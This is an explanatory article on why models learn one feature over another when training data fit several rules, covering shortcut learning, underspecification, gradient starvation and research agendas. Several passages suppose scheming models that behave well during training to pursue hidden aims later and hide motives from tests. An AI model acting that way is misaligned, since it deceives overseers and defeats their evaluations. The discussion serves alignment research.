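# Theories of generalisation in large language models: what decides which feature a model learns

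## Features, shortcuts and data that fits more than one rule

Generalisation is how a trained model handles inputs that were not in its training data. Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, learn from examples, and a set of examples nearly always fits more than one rule. For example, a developer might train a classifier to separate computer code from ordinary prose, using code that all has Spanish comments and variable names and prose that is all in English. The model could classify every sample correctly by detecting either code or Spanish. Theories of generalisation try to explain which rule a model will learn, and ideally to predict it before training.

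| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training data, label "code" | Conflict case: content points to "code", language to "prose" |
| Prose | Conflict case: content points to "prose", language to "code" | Training data, label "prose" |

The training data fills one diagonal of this grid, where language and content agree. The other diagonal holds the conflict cases, test inputs on which the two point to different answers. A model that labels Spanish prose "code" and English code "prose" has learned the language, and a model that does the opposite has learned the content. More Spanish code and more English prose would never reveal the difference. (A small language model that researchers fine-tuned on such data went by the language.)

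A feature is a property of a text that a model's behaviour can depend on, such as its language, content or tone, or whether it is true. Here, content is the intended feature because the developer wants the model to use it. Language is a spurious feature because it merely accompanies the content in the training data. These labels depend on the developer's purpose. If someone used the same files to build a language detector, language would be the intended feature and content would be spurious.

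Learning the wrong rule can do more harm than misfiling Spanish prose. Suppose a company trains a monitor to detect flattery by a chatbot, and all its examples of flattery come from conversations with users who were seeking praise. The monitor may learn to detect such users and miss flattery aimed at anyone else. The rule a model learns can also affect its behaviour far beyond the training task. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow set of harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

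### How training leaves the choice open

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to lower a loss, which measures how bad the outputs are. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69. Suppose one setting of the parameters implements the content rule and another implements the language rule, both with 99% confidence. Both settings then have a loss of about 0.01 on every training example, so the loss can't determine which rule the model learns. That depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner adopt one rule over another when both fit the training data.

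In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset, such as the labelled code and prose. By then the parameters already encode a great deal about Spanish and code, and whatever they encode becomes part of the inductive bias for the new task. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the model's outputs instead of supplying correct answers, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Rewards can be ambiguous too, since a model that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests may learn to write correct code or just code that passes those tests.

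A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes between input and output. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A probe trained only to tell Spanish code from English prose could rely on either the language or the type of text, and the same ambiguity arises when researchers fine-tune a model on that data.

Researchers often use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), to measure how firmly a classifier follows one feature. The value is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 4.6 at 99% and about −4.6 at 1%. For each conflict case, one can count the log-odds as positive when they favour the answer implied by the text's language, then average over the two conflict cells. This cancels any general bias towards the label "code", which would raise the score on Spanish prose and lower it equally on English code.

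Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, built a dataset of 200 examples that all fit two rules. Each example gives two numbers and an answer, which is both the first number plus 2 and the second number minus 2. The rules disagree in conflict cases such as 17 and 5, where the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. In these cases, after plain fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, followed the first-number rule 65.3% of the time and the second-number rule 34.7%. The shares add up to 100%, so the model had learned to add or subtract 2 and varied only in which number it used. Its preference may have been for the position or for the script, because the first number appeared in Chinese numerals and the second in English words.

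### Why a low test loss does not settle the matter

Developers normally check a model on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. They split the data at random, so the test examples come from the same source as the training examples. For the code-or-prose classifier, the test set contains more Spanish code and more English prose. A low test loss rules out a model that has merely memorised its training samples, but a model that follows either the content rule or the language rule would get a perfect score.

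Classical generalisation bounds have the same limit. One standard version concerns a fixed list of M rules and n training examples, drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

where the true error is the average error over new examples from that source. With two rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound puts the error of each rule below 1.7%. That is correct for both of them. On Spanish prose and English code, however, the content rule is always right and the language rule always wrong. There is no contradiction, because the bound limits an average, and texts that the source never produces have no weight in that average. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) states the point in general form: the inequality behind the standard bound fails when test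 data come from another distribution, and the bound fails with it.

Better bounds of this type would not help. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derived bounds for language models that tighten as the models grow, but these apply to the pre-training objective, and so to text like the pre-training text. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that long-standing bounds do explain the success of large networks, given a soft preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. Such a preference is an inductive bias, and it might well decide between language and content, but predicting the outcome would still require knowing which rule is simpler for the network.

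A better learning algorithm would not solve the problem. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves this using two possible target rules, with every training sample drawn from the region where they agree. The labelled samples are identical whichever rule is true, so any learner must return the same classifier in both cases. For at least one of the rules, that classifier's error exceeds the permitted tolerance, regardless of sample size.

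A few conflict cases in the training data may not be enough to stop a model from relying on a spurious feature. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) studies a grid like the one above, for a training objective that rewards internal representations in which the classes lie far apart. Even when all four cells occur in training, a classifier built on the spurious feature can come arbitrarily close to the optimum if the conflict cases are rare enough. Similarly, if one training text in a thousand is a conflict case, getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the ordinary error rate.

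### Language models with the same loss and different behaviour

A language model produces text as well as labels, and there the gap is wider. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that such models are non-identifiable: even unlimited data and a perfect test loss would not pin down a single model. Their argument starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's distribution q lies from the true distribution p:

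KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/q(x) )

The divergence is a sum over texts x, and each term is weighted by p(x). A prompt that never occurs under p adds nothing to the sum, so two models can continue it in entirely different ways and both have a divergence of zero.

Reizinger and colleagues used a simple artificial language of strings such as aabb, defined by two rules: a string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. A prompt such as abaa already breaks the ordering rule, but a model can still balance the counts by adding two b's. Small Transformers (the standard architecture for language models) balanced the counts on 43.7% of such prompts after ordinary training. The researchers then trained more models with an extra loss on ungrammatical prompts, using unbalanced completions for some models and balanced completions for others. The share of prompts with balanced counts fell to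 0% in the first group and rose to 83% in the second. Validation loss, measured on grammatical strings, hardly changed: it was 0.0215 after ordinary training, 0.0223 with the unbalanced completions and 0.0199 with the balanced ones.

Those extremes came from deliberate training on the conflict cases. They show that the loss does not measure the difference, but they are weak evidence of how much results would vary under ordinary training. The 20 ordinary runs are better evidence of that. They differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting parameters, and their results ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

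Real pre-training data is so varied that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. For this case, Reizinger and colleagues prove a weaker result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They take an idealised model with this ability and swap its two most probable answers, but only on prompts that consist of a list of worked examples. The altered model no longer learns from its prompt, but such prompts become exponentially rarer as the list grows, so the divergence between the two models can be made arbitrarily small. The construction is artificial, and nobody suggests that training would produce it, but it shows that a near-perfect loss cannot by itself explain why real models learn in context.

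Two models that compute exactly the same function with different parameters may respond differently to the same fine-tuning, even though no prompt would reveal a difference between them beforehand. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports a related effect, in which larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss.

That paper also introduced the term "saturation regime", which Reizinger and colleagues contrast with the interpolation regime of earlier theory. In the interpolation regime, many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data almost perfectly, and the open question is whether training finds one with a low test loss. In the saturation regime, many models also reach the minimum test loss, and the open question is what other properties the trained model has. The saturation regime is an idealisation of pre-training,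 since larger models keep lowering the loss. It describes the code-or-prose classifier well, because a model can drive both training and test loss almost to zero with either rule.

Scale may narrow the differences somewhat. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models with different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. However, they measured average divergence per token, which can be low even when models disagree greatly on rare prompts.

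Ordinary training can lead models to learn qualitatively different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small Transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as "))((", where the numbers match but the nesting is wrong, most models fell into two clusters, one that counted brackets and one that checked the nesting. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, while models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the random seed and the training settings.

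A third cluster of models accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, whatever came after it. That rule does not fit the training data, since it gets half of the invalid strings wrong, and these models did not use it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training, and that later training suppressed it only on the kind of input the training data covered. A conflict case can therefore reveal behaviour that matches neither rule the experimenter had in mind.

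### Where the question comes from

The question is older than current language models. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures under the name "shortcut learning", in which a network adopts a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such choices to four sources of inductive bias: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation procedure. The architecture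 mattered most directly in this example because, according to the paper, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, since it applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image.

Studies of BERT, an early language model from Google, found that the feature a model learned could vary even when all four stayed the same. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but it ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

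D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The researchers pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models, which differed only in their random seeds, agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

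D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a more familiar failure, in which the spurious feature carries information that the intended feature lacks. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected a doctor's judgement, which could draw on more than the photograph showed, so the most accurate model on that data had to use them. Retraining with a new random seed would therefore produce the same fault. When the intended feature predicts the label as well as the spurious one, a model that uses the intended feature can be just as accurate, but a training procedure based only on accuracy cannot select for it.

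## What a theory would have to predict

When two rules give the same accuracy, something else about training determines which one a model learns. Several research groups have called for a theory of what that is. Their approaches differ, but three of their agendas are specific enough to yield a list of requirements for such a theory.

### The policy a model learns by default

In *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, the AI safety researcher Daniel Tan asks which of several policies with similar loss a language model tends to learn by default. Tan calls this tendency a "generalization propensity". A policy is a mapping from a model's inputs to its outputs, so the content rule and the language rule are two policies.

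Tan gives two reasons for studying generalisation: developers can never train a model on every context it will meet in use, and some kinds of misbehaviour are hard to select against by observing the model. For example, a scheming model, which behaves well for now in order to pursue hidden aims later, may act like a well-intentioned one during training. It would therefore help if models tended to learn the good policy by default.

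Tan measures a propensity by pairing a narrow training signal with an evaluation of a broader trait. In emergent misalignment, Tan's usual example, the model is trained on a narrow set of harmful examples and tested for harmful behaviour elsewhere. The code-or-prose experiment has the same form, with Spanish code and English prose as the training signal and the conflict cases as the evaluation. Tan wants to collect many such pairs to build something like a personality profile of a model, and then find out which changes to training alter the profile. Candidates include filtering the pre-training data and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it elsewhere.

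Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) came close to carrying out the first half of this programme in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models on 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness, one trait at a time, with 50 example answers for each. They then measured how far each of the other traits had moved. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

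The researchers also compared ways of forecasting these side effects, scoring each by its rank correlation with the results (1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation). The best forecast for one model came from fine-tuning the other two on the same trait, and it scored 0.71. Instructing a model to display the trait, without training it, scored 0.58. Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the evaluations but not the results, scored about 0.35, and the known correlations between similar traits in people scored 0.32. The best forecasts therefore came from running a similar experiment rather than from a general principle. Hunter and colleagues conclude that generalisation "remains hard to predict". They ran each combination of trait, model and method only once, so they could not measure how much of any single result was chance. However, the agreement between models suggests that chance did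 not dominate.

### Explanations that arrive too late

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds outside research on alignment, and its *Learning Theory* lists open questions for applicants. In the section on training dynamics, AISI observes that developers choose only a few settings, such as the learning rate, the batch size, the order of the data and the optimiser (the rule for updating the parameters), yet these guide how billions of parameters change over millions of steps. AISI would like to find a few summary variables that follow predictable laws, so that a developer could anticipate where training with a given configuration will end up.

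AISI asks for a map of the different solutions that training runs with the same architecture can reach, like a phase diagram in physics. The map would show which measurable quantities distinguish the solutions and which training conditions lead to each. One candidate quantity AISI names is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how learning trades accuracy against complexity. AISI also asks whether one intervention at a critical moment could redirect a run, or whether training would need continuous correction.

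The section on inductive bias traces it to the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data, the way the model splits text into tokens and several other design decisions. It raises the question of how each of them shapes the bias, and how the bias then shapes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. It describes most current explanations of failures on such inputs as "post-hoc stories", such as the remark that a model relied on a brittle shortcut, and calls for quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.

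The code-or-prose classifier shows why this complaint matters. After it labelled Spanish prose "code", anyone could explain that it had used the language as a shortcut. If it had followed the content instead, they could have said that pre-training had given it a robust concept of code. This kind of account doesn't predict which outcome will occur, because it fits both equally well.

The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most current alignment methods work by shaping the training data. If so, developers influence generalisation only indirectly, and they need a theory that predicts how a change in the data will change what the model learns.

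### One behaviour, several motives

*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026) starts from the problem that the same behaviour can fit several conflicting motives, which it calls behavioural degeneracy. A model might refuse to cheat on a test because it values honesty or because it expects its grader to penalise cheating. Tests of the finished model can't separate these motives if both lead to the same action in every situation tested. Anthropic recommends research on the related question of how a model's persona affects its behaviour in situations that training did not cover.

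The developmental agenda proposes to model how motives form during training. It would describe a model by a few latent variables, which are numbers that researchers infer from behaviour and interpret as goals, values or beliefs. The plan rests on four assumptions:

- Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs has some structure.
- A few interpretable variables can capture that structure.
- Information about the training is enough to predict how those variables change.
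- Relationships learned from some models carry over to training sequences that nobody has tried.

Under the third assumption, information about the training can include the data, the architecture and the optimiser, but not any measurement of the trained model's behaviour or internals.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested the approach on small agents that navigate mazes. They used reinforcement learning to train each agent to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of the agents on a second object. An agent trained only on red crosses could have learned to seek red things or crosses. A maze with a blue cross and a red diamond is a conflict case.

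Brown and Young's model gives each object a value

v = φ · Sw

where φ records the object's colour and shape, w holds ten latent numbers, and S is a matrix that describes how readily the network comes to value each feature. The log-odds that an agent prefers one object to another equal the difference between their values. Simulated training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a fixed ceiling, 1/τ.

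The simplest case shows how this produces a forecast. Suppose S contains only one learning strength per feature, a for the cross shape and b for red, and w starts at zero. Training on red crosses then divides the ceiling between the two features in proportion to the squares of their strengths:

v(blue cross) = (1/τ) · a²/(a² + b²)

v(red diamond) = (1/τ) · b²/(a² + b²)

If a is twice b, the cross shape receives 80% of the value and the colour 20%. The agent should then prefer the blue cross with log-odds of 0.6/τ.

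The full model uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects in sequence. This is good evidence that a theory of the required kind can exist. But the setting was favourable, because each object had two clean features, and the researchers used one architecture and one random seed per agent. According to *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, nobody has yet directly shown that the third and fourth assumptions hold for language models.

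### Five requirements

None of the agendas includes a standard for judging whether a theory succeeds, but together they imply five requirements. The table applies these to the code-or-prose classifier, using invented figures.

| What the theory must do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the training data, the pre-trained model and the training procedure | The forecast uses the labelled files, the model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuning settings | The forecast needs the activations of the fine-tuned model |
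| Predict behaviour on conflict cases, with a size | "Spanish prose will get the label 'code' with log-odds of 5, and English code the label 'prose' with log-odds of 4" | "The model will take a shortcut" |
| Commit before training | The researchers record the forecast before fine-tuning starts | The explanation appears after the test on Spanish prose |
| Cover variation between runs | "95% of random seeds will give a model that follows the language" | "The model will follow the language", with no estimate of how many seeds will not |
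| Identify what would flip the result | "The model will follow the content if the prompt asks for code or prose, but not if we double the amount of Spanish code" | "Language is the stronger feature", with no condition under which it would lose |

A theory needs all three inputs because changing any of them can change which feature the model learns. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports running the code-or-prose experiment on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and repeating it with hundreds of other pairs of features. The author, who did much of the work with AI tools, puts the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%. Fine-tuning and probing ranked the features differently (rank correlation 0.63), even with the same pre-trained model and training passages. The data mattered too. When the model learned to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones,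 it relied on mood, but it relied on confidence when the data paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness. A theory that compared mood with confidence without considering how the data combined them would get one of these cases wrong.

A theory should predict both which feature will win and by how much, because a monitor that occasionally follows the wrong feature is a different problem from one that always does. It should also make a separate prediction for each kind of conflict case. In the feature-strength experiments, about 40% of fine-tuning runs on closely matched features produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. Averaging over the two kinds of conflict case hides this bias, because a model that confidently answers "code" every time scores zero, the same as an undecided model. A complete theory would also have to predict behaviour that matches neither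 rule, as when the bracket-judging models accepted any string with the right first character.

Committing to a prediction in advance rules out post-hoc stories but still allows learning from earlier experiments. Brown and Young fitted their model to some agents and tested it on others, which is legitimate. The best forecast in the study by Hunter and colleagues is a borderline case, because it came before any measurement of the target model but required training other models on the same trait first. Such a forecast could save a developer money if the other models are small, but it explains little about why the trait spreads as it does. A successful forecast is stronger evidence for a theory when the new case differs substantially from the cases used to fit it.

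Earlier experiments with BERT and other models found that the random seed alone can change which feature a model uses, so a theory should predict how often each outcome occurs. Testing such a prediction takes repeated training runs. If a theory predicts that 95% of runs will produce a model that follows the language rather than the content, a single model that follows the content is hardly evidence against it, since one run in twenty should turn out that way. But if the theory were right, five or more such models in twenty runs would have only about a 0.3% chance of occurring.

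**Interventions.** Tan wants to control generalisation as well as understand it, and AISI wants to turn the factors behind learning into "levers of control". In the feature-strength experiments, a prompt that asked the model to distinguish code from prose made the fine-tuned model follow the content, but it did not have that effect on the probe. Someone who knew only that language had beaten content under a neutral prompt could not have predicted either result. Interventions can also separate theories that make the same prediction about an ordinary run. One theory might predict that language wins because the model learns it sooner, and another because it allows a simpler solution. Researchers could tell them apart only by changing the speed or the simplicity and checking whether language still wins.

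### Inductive bias and scheming

These requirements leave open which concepts a theory should use. A commenter questioned whether research on inductive bias was relevant to Tan's post, since they understood the term to mean something at a much lower level of abstraction than scheming. They asked whether they had misunderstood the term, whether Tan was using it as a metaphor, or whether Tan believed that low-level biases could explain a property such as scheming.

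Tan agreed that the levels differ. The post had introduced "generalisation propensities" as another name for the inductive biases of language models, but in the reply Tan reported trying to avoid the term "inductive biases". Tan is mainly interested in an empirical science that studies the high-level propensities directly, but still expects to borrow from machine learning. Research on when networks lose their ability to learn might show how to make good behaviour resist later training. A model's starting point probably matters too, since a model may learn a policy more easily if it already contains circuitry it can reuse. Simple models of when networks memorise and when they generalise might explain why some training has broad effects and some has narrow ones. Tan thinks a theory of high-level propensities must be consistent with the theories of these simpler phenomena and also go beyond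 them.

*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* takes a similar position, using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. The agenda places goals and beliefs at the first two levels, and weights and activations at the third.

The maze experiments show one way to connect the levels. The matrix S belongs to a theory about what agents value, but its entries reflect the network's architecture. Brown and Young found that shape usually counted for more than colour, and they attribute this to a known bias of convolutional networks. They measure this low-level bias and do not try to derive it, so a new architecture would need new measurements.

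Scheming is harder to test, because researchers can't construct conflict cases for it as easily as they can put a blue cross and a red diamond in a maze. They would need a situation in which a scheming model would act on its hidden aims, but a model that recognised the test could behave well. Researchers would therefore have to judge a theory of scheming partly by how well it predicts features that are easier to test, such as language and content. Tan's reply leaves open whether success with those features would be good evidence about scheming.

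## The view that the fastest-learned feature wins

If two rules fit the training data equally well, the training algorithm may decide which one the model learns. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm, changes a network's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply. Networks learn some features much faster than others this way. On this view, the fastest-learned feature wins because it removes the error that the model would have needed to learn the rest. The classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose would sort by language if it learned to use language before content, since it would then label every training sample correctly and have little error left to learn from.

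The view holds that features differ in learning speed for identifiable reasons, and that a feature learned early keeps its advantage. The evidence for the first claim is considerably stronger.

### Why some features are faster

In linear regression, the model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Telgarsky, in *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, gives the formula for how quickly gradient descent fits each direction in the data, where a direction is a fixed combination of the input numbers. If s measures how strongly the inputs vary along a direction and η is the learning rate, then after t steps

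remaining error in the weight = (1 − ηs²)ᵗ × initial error

With a learning rate of 0.1 and two directions of strength 2 and 1, each step leaves 60% of the error in the stronger direction and 90% in the weaker. After ten steps, 0.6% of the error remains in the stronger direction and 35% in the weaker.

Adding a layer creates another reason for some features to be learned faster than others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear operation between them. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns differently. The paper assumes that inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, which removes the speed differences in the formula above and leaves only the correlation between inputs and outputs. A standard decomposition splits this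 correlation into separate modes, each of which links one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s.

For each mode, the network has a weight a leading into its hidden layer and a weight b leading out, so it has learned the mode to the extent u = ab. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to b(s − ab), and b at a rate proportional to a(s − ab). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and

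τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again near the end. The learning curve is therefore S-shaped, with a long plateau followed by a rapid rise. From a starting value u₀, the network reaches the halfway point at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

If both modes start at 0.001, a mode of strength 2 is half learned after about 1.9τ and a mode of strength 1 after about 3.5τ. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 4% of its final value. A single-layer network would learn both at the same relative pace on these data, so the gap in timing comes from depth. Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on the same task, and its learning curves were similar. They caution that the similarity probably depends on the problem.

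These results concern only the order in which a model learns features. The modes do not interact, and each eventually reaches its full strength, so the model still learns the slow features. The view can explain why a model would follow the language and neglect the content only if features also compete.

### How an early lead can last

When two features predict the same label, learning one slows the learning of the other, because it reduces the error that drives learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea into a more general theory.

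The mechanism depends on the usual loss for classifiers, −ln p. Let the margin m be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct label. The loss on one example is then ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the gradient that the example contributes has size

1/(1 + eᵐ)

At the start of training, the margin is about 0 and the gradient is 0.5. At a margin of 4, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 98%, the gradient is 0.018. If the language feature alone has brought every sample to a margin of 4, the content feature receives about one twenty-eighth of the gradient it received at the start. The gradient never reaches zero, so the model can go on learning, but very slowly. In a linear model, raising the margin from 4 to 8 takes about 51 times as long as raising it from 0 to 4.

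Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its parameters. The theorem describes the end point of training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so more training would not undo the starvation in that setting.

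In their simplest experiment, the researchers trained a small network to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a vertical line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several common forms of regularisation made no difference.

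They also proposed a remedy, spectral decoupling, which replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the size of the outputs. This discourages the network from becoming very confident based on one feature. They tested it by training networks to tell low digits from high ones in coloured images of handwritten digits. Colour usually matched the correct label in the training images and the wrong label in the test images. Accuracy on the test images was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling.

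This is not clear evidence about speed, because colour was also the more predictive feature. Deliberate errors in the labels meant that the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% to 90%. Ordinary training learned to use colour, as it would have done even if both features had been equally fast to learn. Spectral decoupling reduced accuracy on the training data from 91.1% to 70.0%, and the researchers tuned it with access to the test images. The experiment does show that changing the loss can alter which feature dominates while the data stay the same.

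### A worked example

A small example makes the competition exact. Suppose a large feature has the value +2 or −2 and a small feature has the value +1 or −1, and both always have the same sign as the label. The model has to output the label itself, +1 or −1, and trains on squared error. If its weights are w₁ and w₂, its output on a positive example is 2w₁ + w₂, so any pair of weights with

2w₁ + w₂ = 1

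has zero loss. One solution uses only the large feature (w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0), another uses only the small one (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1), and there are infinitely many mixtures.

In the linear model, the remaining error is r = 1 − (2w₁ + w₂). Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate 2r and w₂ at the rate r. Both weights start at zero, so w₁ is always twice w₂, and training stops at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2. The large feature then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the output and the small one contributes 0.2. This 80/20 split matches the formula from the maze experiments.

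**The diagonal network.** Now let each weight be the square of a parameter, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂². This is equivalent to a two-layer network in which each feature has its own path and the two weights on a path are equal. Gradient descent on u₁ and u₂ gives

dw₁/dt = 8r·w₁ and dw₂/dt = 4r·w₂

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, so a lead compounds. The logarithm of w₁ grows twice as fast as the logarithm of w₂, which means that w₁ has multiplied by the square of whatever factor w₂ has multiplied by. If both start at 0.001, this gives w₁ = 1000·w₂². Substituting into the condition for zero loss gives

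2000·w₂² + w₂ = 1

and so w₂ ≈ 0.022 and w₁ ≈ 0.489. The weight on the large feature has grown 489-fold and the other only 22-fold by the time the error is gone. The large feature contributes about 0.98 of the output and the small one 0.02.

In a conflict case, the large feature might be +2 and the small one −1. The table shows the output for such a case and how much larger than usual the small feature would have to be to reverse the answer.

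| Model | Starting weights | Share of large feature | Share of small feature | Output in conflict case | Small feature needed to reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4 times usual size |
| Diagonal | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Diagonal | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 44 times |
| Diagonal | 0.000001 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 | 0.999 | about 1,400 times |

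All four models have zero training loss and follow the large feature in the ordinary conflict case, but they differ in how completely they neglect the small one. This depends on the architecture and the starting weights, which cannot be determined from the training data. Even here, predicting what a model will learn requires knowing the size of each feature in the input. Size is easy to define when the features are two numbers, but hard to define for a feature such as "written in Spanish".

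### Simplicity and availability

Two experimental studies of small networks and image classifiers shaped this view before researchers applied it to language models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature could predict the label, but some needed a more complicated rule. A single threshold on the simplest feature separated the two classes. Along a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternated in five bands, so a classifier needed four linear pieces to separate them.

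To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. They then measured how well the network still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The score fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex features together, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the complex features were not too hard to learn.

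Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. The researchers also proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, the weights on the simple feature grow large while those on a 3-slab feature barely move from their starting values.

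In a further experiment, the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels, while each complex 7-slab feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had presumably memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong. Starvation alone does not easily explain this result, because the 5% of examples that the simple feature got wrong still produced a large error, and that error did not lead the networks to use the better features.

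These experiments vary how simple a feature is, not how fast the model learns it. They support the speed view if models also learn simple features faster, which is plausible but needs separate evidence. Simplicity could instead directly affect which feature a model learns, for example through the complexity that the local learning coefficient measures.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties that earlier studies had often mixed. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the right answer in the training data. Availability is how easily a learner picks the feature up from its input, regardless of how predictive it is. The researchers generated data from two hidden numbers, each with its own noise, and embedded them in 100 input dimensions. They made one number more available by multiplying its signal by a larger factor.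 They kept the less available feature's predictivity at 90% of labels and varied that of the more available feature, the shortcut, up to the same level.

They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which relies on each feature only as much as the data justify. When both features predicted 90% of labels, networks relied too much on the more available one. When one feature was sufficiently more available than the other, networks relied mainly on it even if it was less predictive. The bias grew with the number of layers. In images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied on whichever shape was larger, even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably.

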